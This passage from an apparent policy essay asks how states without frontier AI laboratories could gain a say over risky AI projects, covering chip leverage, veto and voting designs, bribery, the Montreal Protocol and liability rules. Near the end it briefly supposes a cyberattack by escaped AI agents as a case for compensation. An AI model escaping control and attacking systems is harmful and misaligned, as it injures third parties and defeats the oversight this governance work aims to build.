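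Stanciuc noted the day after publication that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Britain and France are not typical third-party states, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the developer Mistral is French. Their absence is weak evidence that they opposed international oversight, because both had plans of their own. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency, and France held its own meeting in November. On 12 November Britain and Norway announced that they would cooperate on AI security and international governance, among other subjects (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

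None of these governments asked for a veto, but the *Call for Control* did ask for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. That request matters because a government gains little from receiving a safety report if it has no one who can understand it.

African, Asian and Latin American governments have usually prioritized access to AI over control of it. The African Union's 2024 strategy focuses on skills, data and computing power for development. In Kigali in 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund. India made development central to the AI summit it hosted in February 2026. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, South Africa and China, called for AI governance centred on the UN, with fair access for developing countries. The Barbados summit declaration of November 2026 dealt mainly with investment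 in the Global South.

These positions are compatible with wanting a say over dangerous research, but they do not show that most of these governments want one. The Dutch copy of the Paris declaration lists Sierra Leone. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada combines safety with a wish for AI that is "widely available to all", and that combination may be the easiest way to persuade such countries to join.

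### Leverage through chips, data centres and markets

Middle powers, states with considerable wealth or influence but less power than the United States or China, could try to use pressure to gain a say that the law does not give them. The UN rights chief, Volker Türk, offered one basis for this in September 2026 when, as Raja reports, he asked countries involved in AI's supply chains, and not only those that host AI, to agree on red lines. In 2025, Alex Amadori and colleagues had proposed that middle powers form a coalition against superintelligence, check each other's compliance and restrict trade with countries that stayed outside.

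The strongest leverage of states without frontier laboratories is over chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korea supplies much of the memory they need, and Japan makes essential chemicals and equipment. Of the four, only the Netherlands signed the *Call for Control*. Norway and the United Arab Emirates have less leverage as hosts of data centres, because a laboratory can move its work to another country. The European Union can restrict sales to its market.

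Indonesia showed in 2007 that a poorer country can use such leverage too. It stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, governments agreed on a framework under which manufacturers promise the organization a share of their vaccines in a pandemic. Other countries needed Indonesia's samples and could not easily get them elsewhere, but withholding them also put the rest of the world at risk.

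Using chips against the United States would be much harder. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington can restrict them as well. The Netherlands has withheld the most advanced machines from China since 2019, but under American pressure. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. American laboratories already own enormous numbers of chips. The United States could also retaliate by cutting a country off from its models, as it briefly cut off all foreigners from Anthropic's newest ones in June 2026. A coalition could probably make its members harder to ignore, but it could not stop a project that was about to start.

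### Refusal, bribery and the cost of waiting

One objection to giving third-party states a vote is that they would refuse too readily, since they do not pay for development or own the companies. Suppose a project has expected benefits of $3 trillion and expected harms of $1 trillion. A country that would suffer 1% of the harm and receive 0.2% of the benefits expects to lose $10 billion and gain $6 billion. It would refuse, although the expected net gain for the world is $2 trillion.

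The country would be reasonable to refuse, because the project would make it worse off. The developer's country could persuade it to agree by offering more than $4 billion in money, medicines or access to models. A vote would give the refusing country a way to bargain for a fair share. If the danger were extinction, no such payment could compensate for it, and a country that refused for that reason would be protecting everyone.

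Individual vetoes are harder to defend. If 190 states each had a veto and an independent 2% chance of refusing a good project, at least one would refuse it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁹⁰). Under majority rule, the same error rate would almost never block a good project.

Rich states or companies could also buy votes. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that a developing country's American aid rose by 59% on average while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A secret ballot would make it harder for a buyer to check how a country voted, but it would also hide the vote from that country's citizens. If approval required a large majority, a buyer would need more votes to get a bad project approved, but a rival laboratory might pay to block a good one and would need fewer votes to do so. Rich countries can be bribed too, and a council of two great powers can trade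 favours.

The leading states would almost certainly reject a veto for each third-party state, but they have accepted shared control in other fields. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The tighter limits bind every party, including the United States and China. Richer countries also pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. They accepted these terms partly because new factories in China and India could have undone their own cuts. The leading AI states need less from most third-party states today, so they have less reason to make a similar bargain.

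Refusing a project can also harm the people the refusal is meant to protect. Suppose a project would lead to treatments that prevent a million deaths a year, mostly in poor countries. Delaying it by two years would then result in two million deaths that the treatments would have prevented. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 4,000. Someone who thinks the danger is real may easily accept that it would, but Norway and Sierra Leone could reasonably disagree about whether to delay, because Sierra Leone would lose more by waiting.

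If states refused one self-improvement project, existing models would remain in use. Approving the project would not guarantee that poorer countries benefited, because the host government might restrict the most capable models to domestic use. A state without a frontier laboratory would therefore need an enforceable promise of access before approving a project, or it might bear the risk without receiving any benefit.

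### Six forms of say

| Form | What a third-party state could do | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Prepare, protest or warn others | Espoo Convention | The project can go ahead |
| Consultation | Comment before the decision and receive reasons | *Pulp Mills* | The host state still decides |
| A seat | See the evidence and argue with the other members | WHO's smallpox committee, which has experts from every region | Others may ignore its advice |
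| Weighted or grouped voting | Block a project together with others | Montreal Protocol | One state cannot block alone |
| Veto | Stop a project alone | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, for the United States and China only | Almost any project could fail if every state had one |
| Compensation | Claim money after harm | Space liability treaty of 1972 | It comes too late to prevent anything |

Consultation would be the easiest to introduce, since the law already requires something like it for environmental harm. It would be much more useful with the rule from *Pulp Mills* that work must wait until the consultation ends. A laboratory that expects to build several generations of models in 390 days would probably not accept a wait that long, but it might accept 30 or 60 days.

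Voting by groups would give states without frontier laboratories a stronger say without giving any single government control. An international body could require approval from a majority of these states as well as a majority of the states that host the laboratories. If the body weighted votes by computing power, however, the states with laboratories would keep the only effective vetoes. At the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend mainly on economic size, the United States can similarly block the most important decisions alone, because they need 85% of the votes and it holds about 16.5%.

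Compensation can work if, after an accident, someone is able to pay and the victims are alive to receive the money. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in January 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. A similar rule for AI could cover a cyberattack by escaped AI agents, and it would give host governments a financial reason to supervise their laboratories. But states would have to agree to the rule before an accident, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe that left few survivors.
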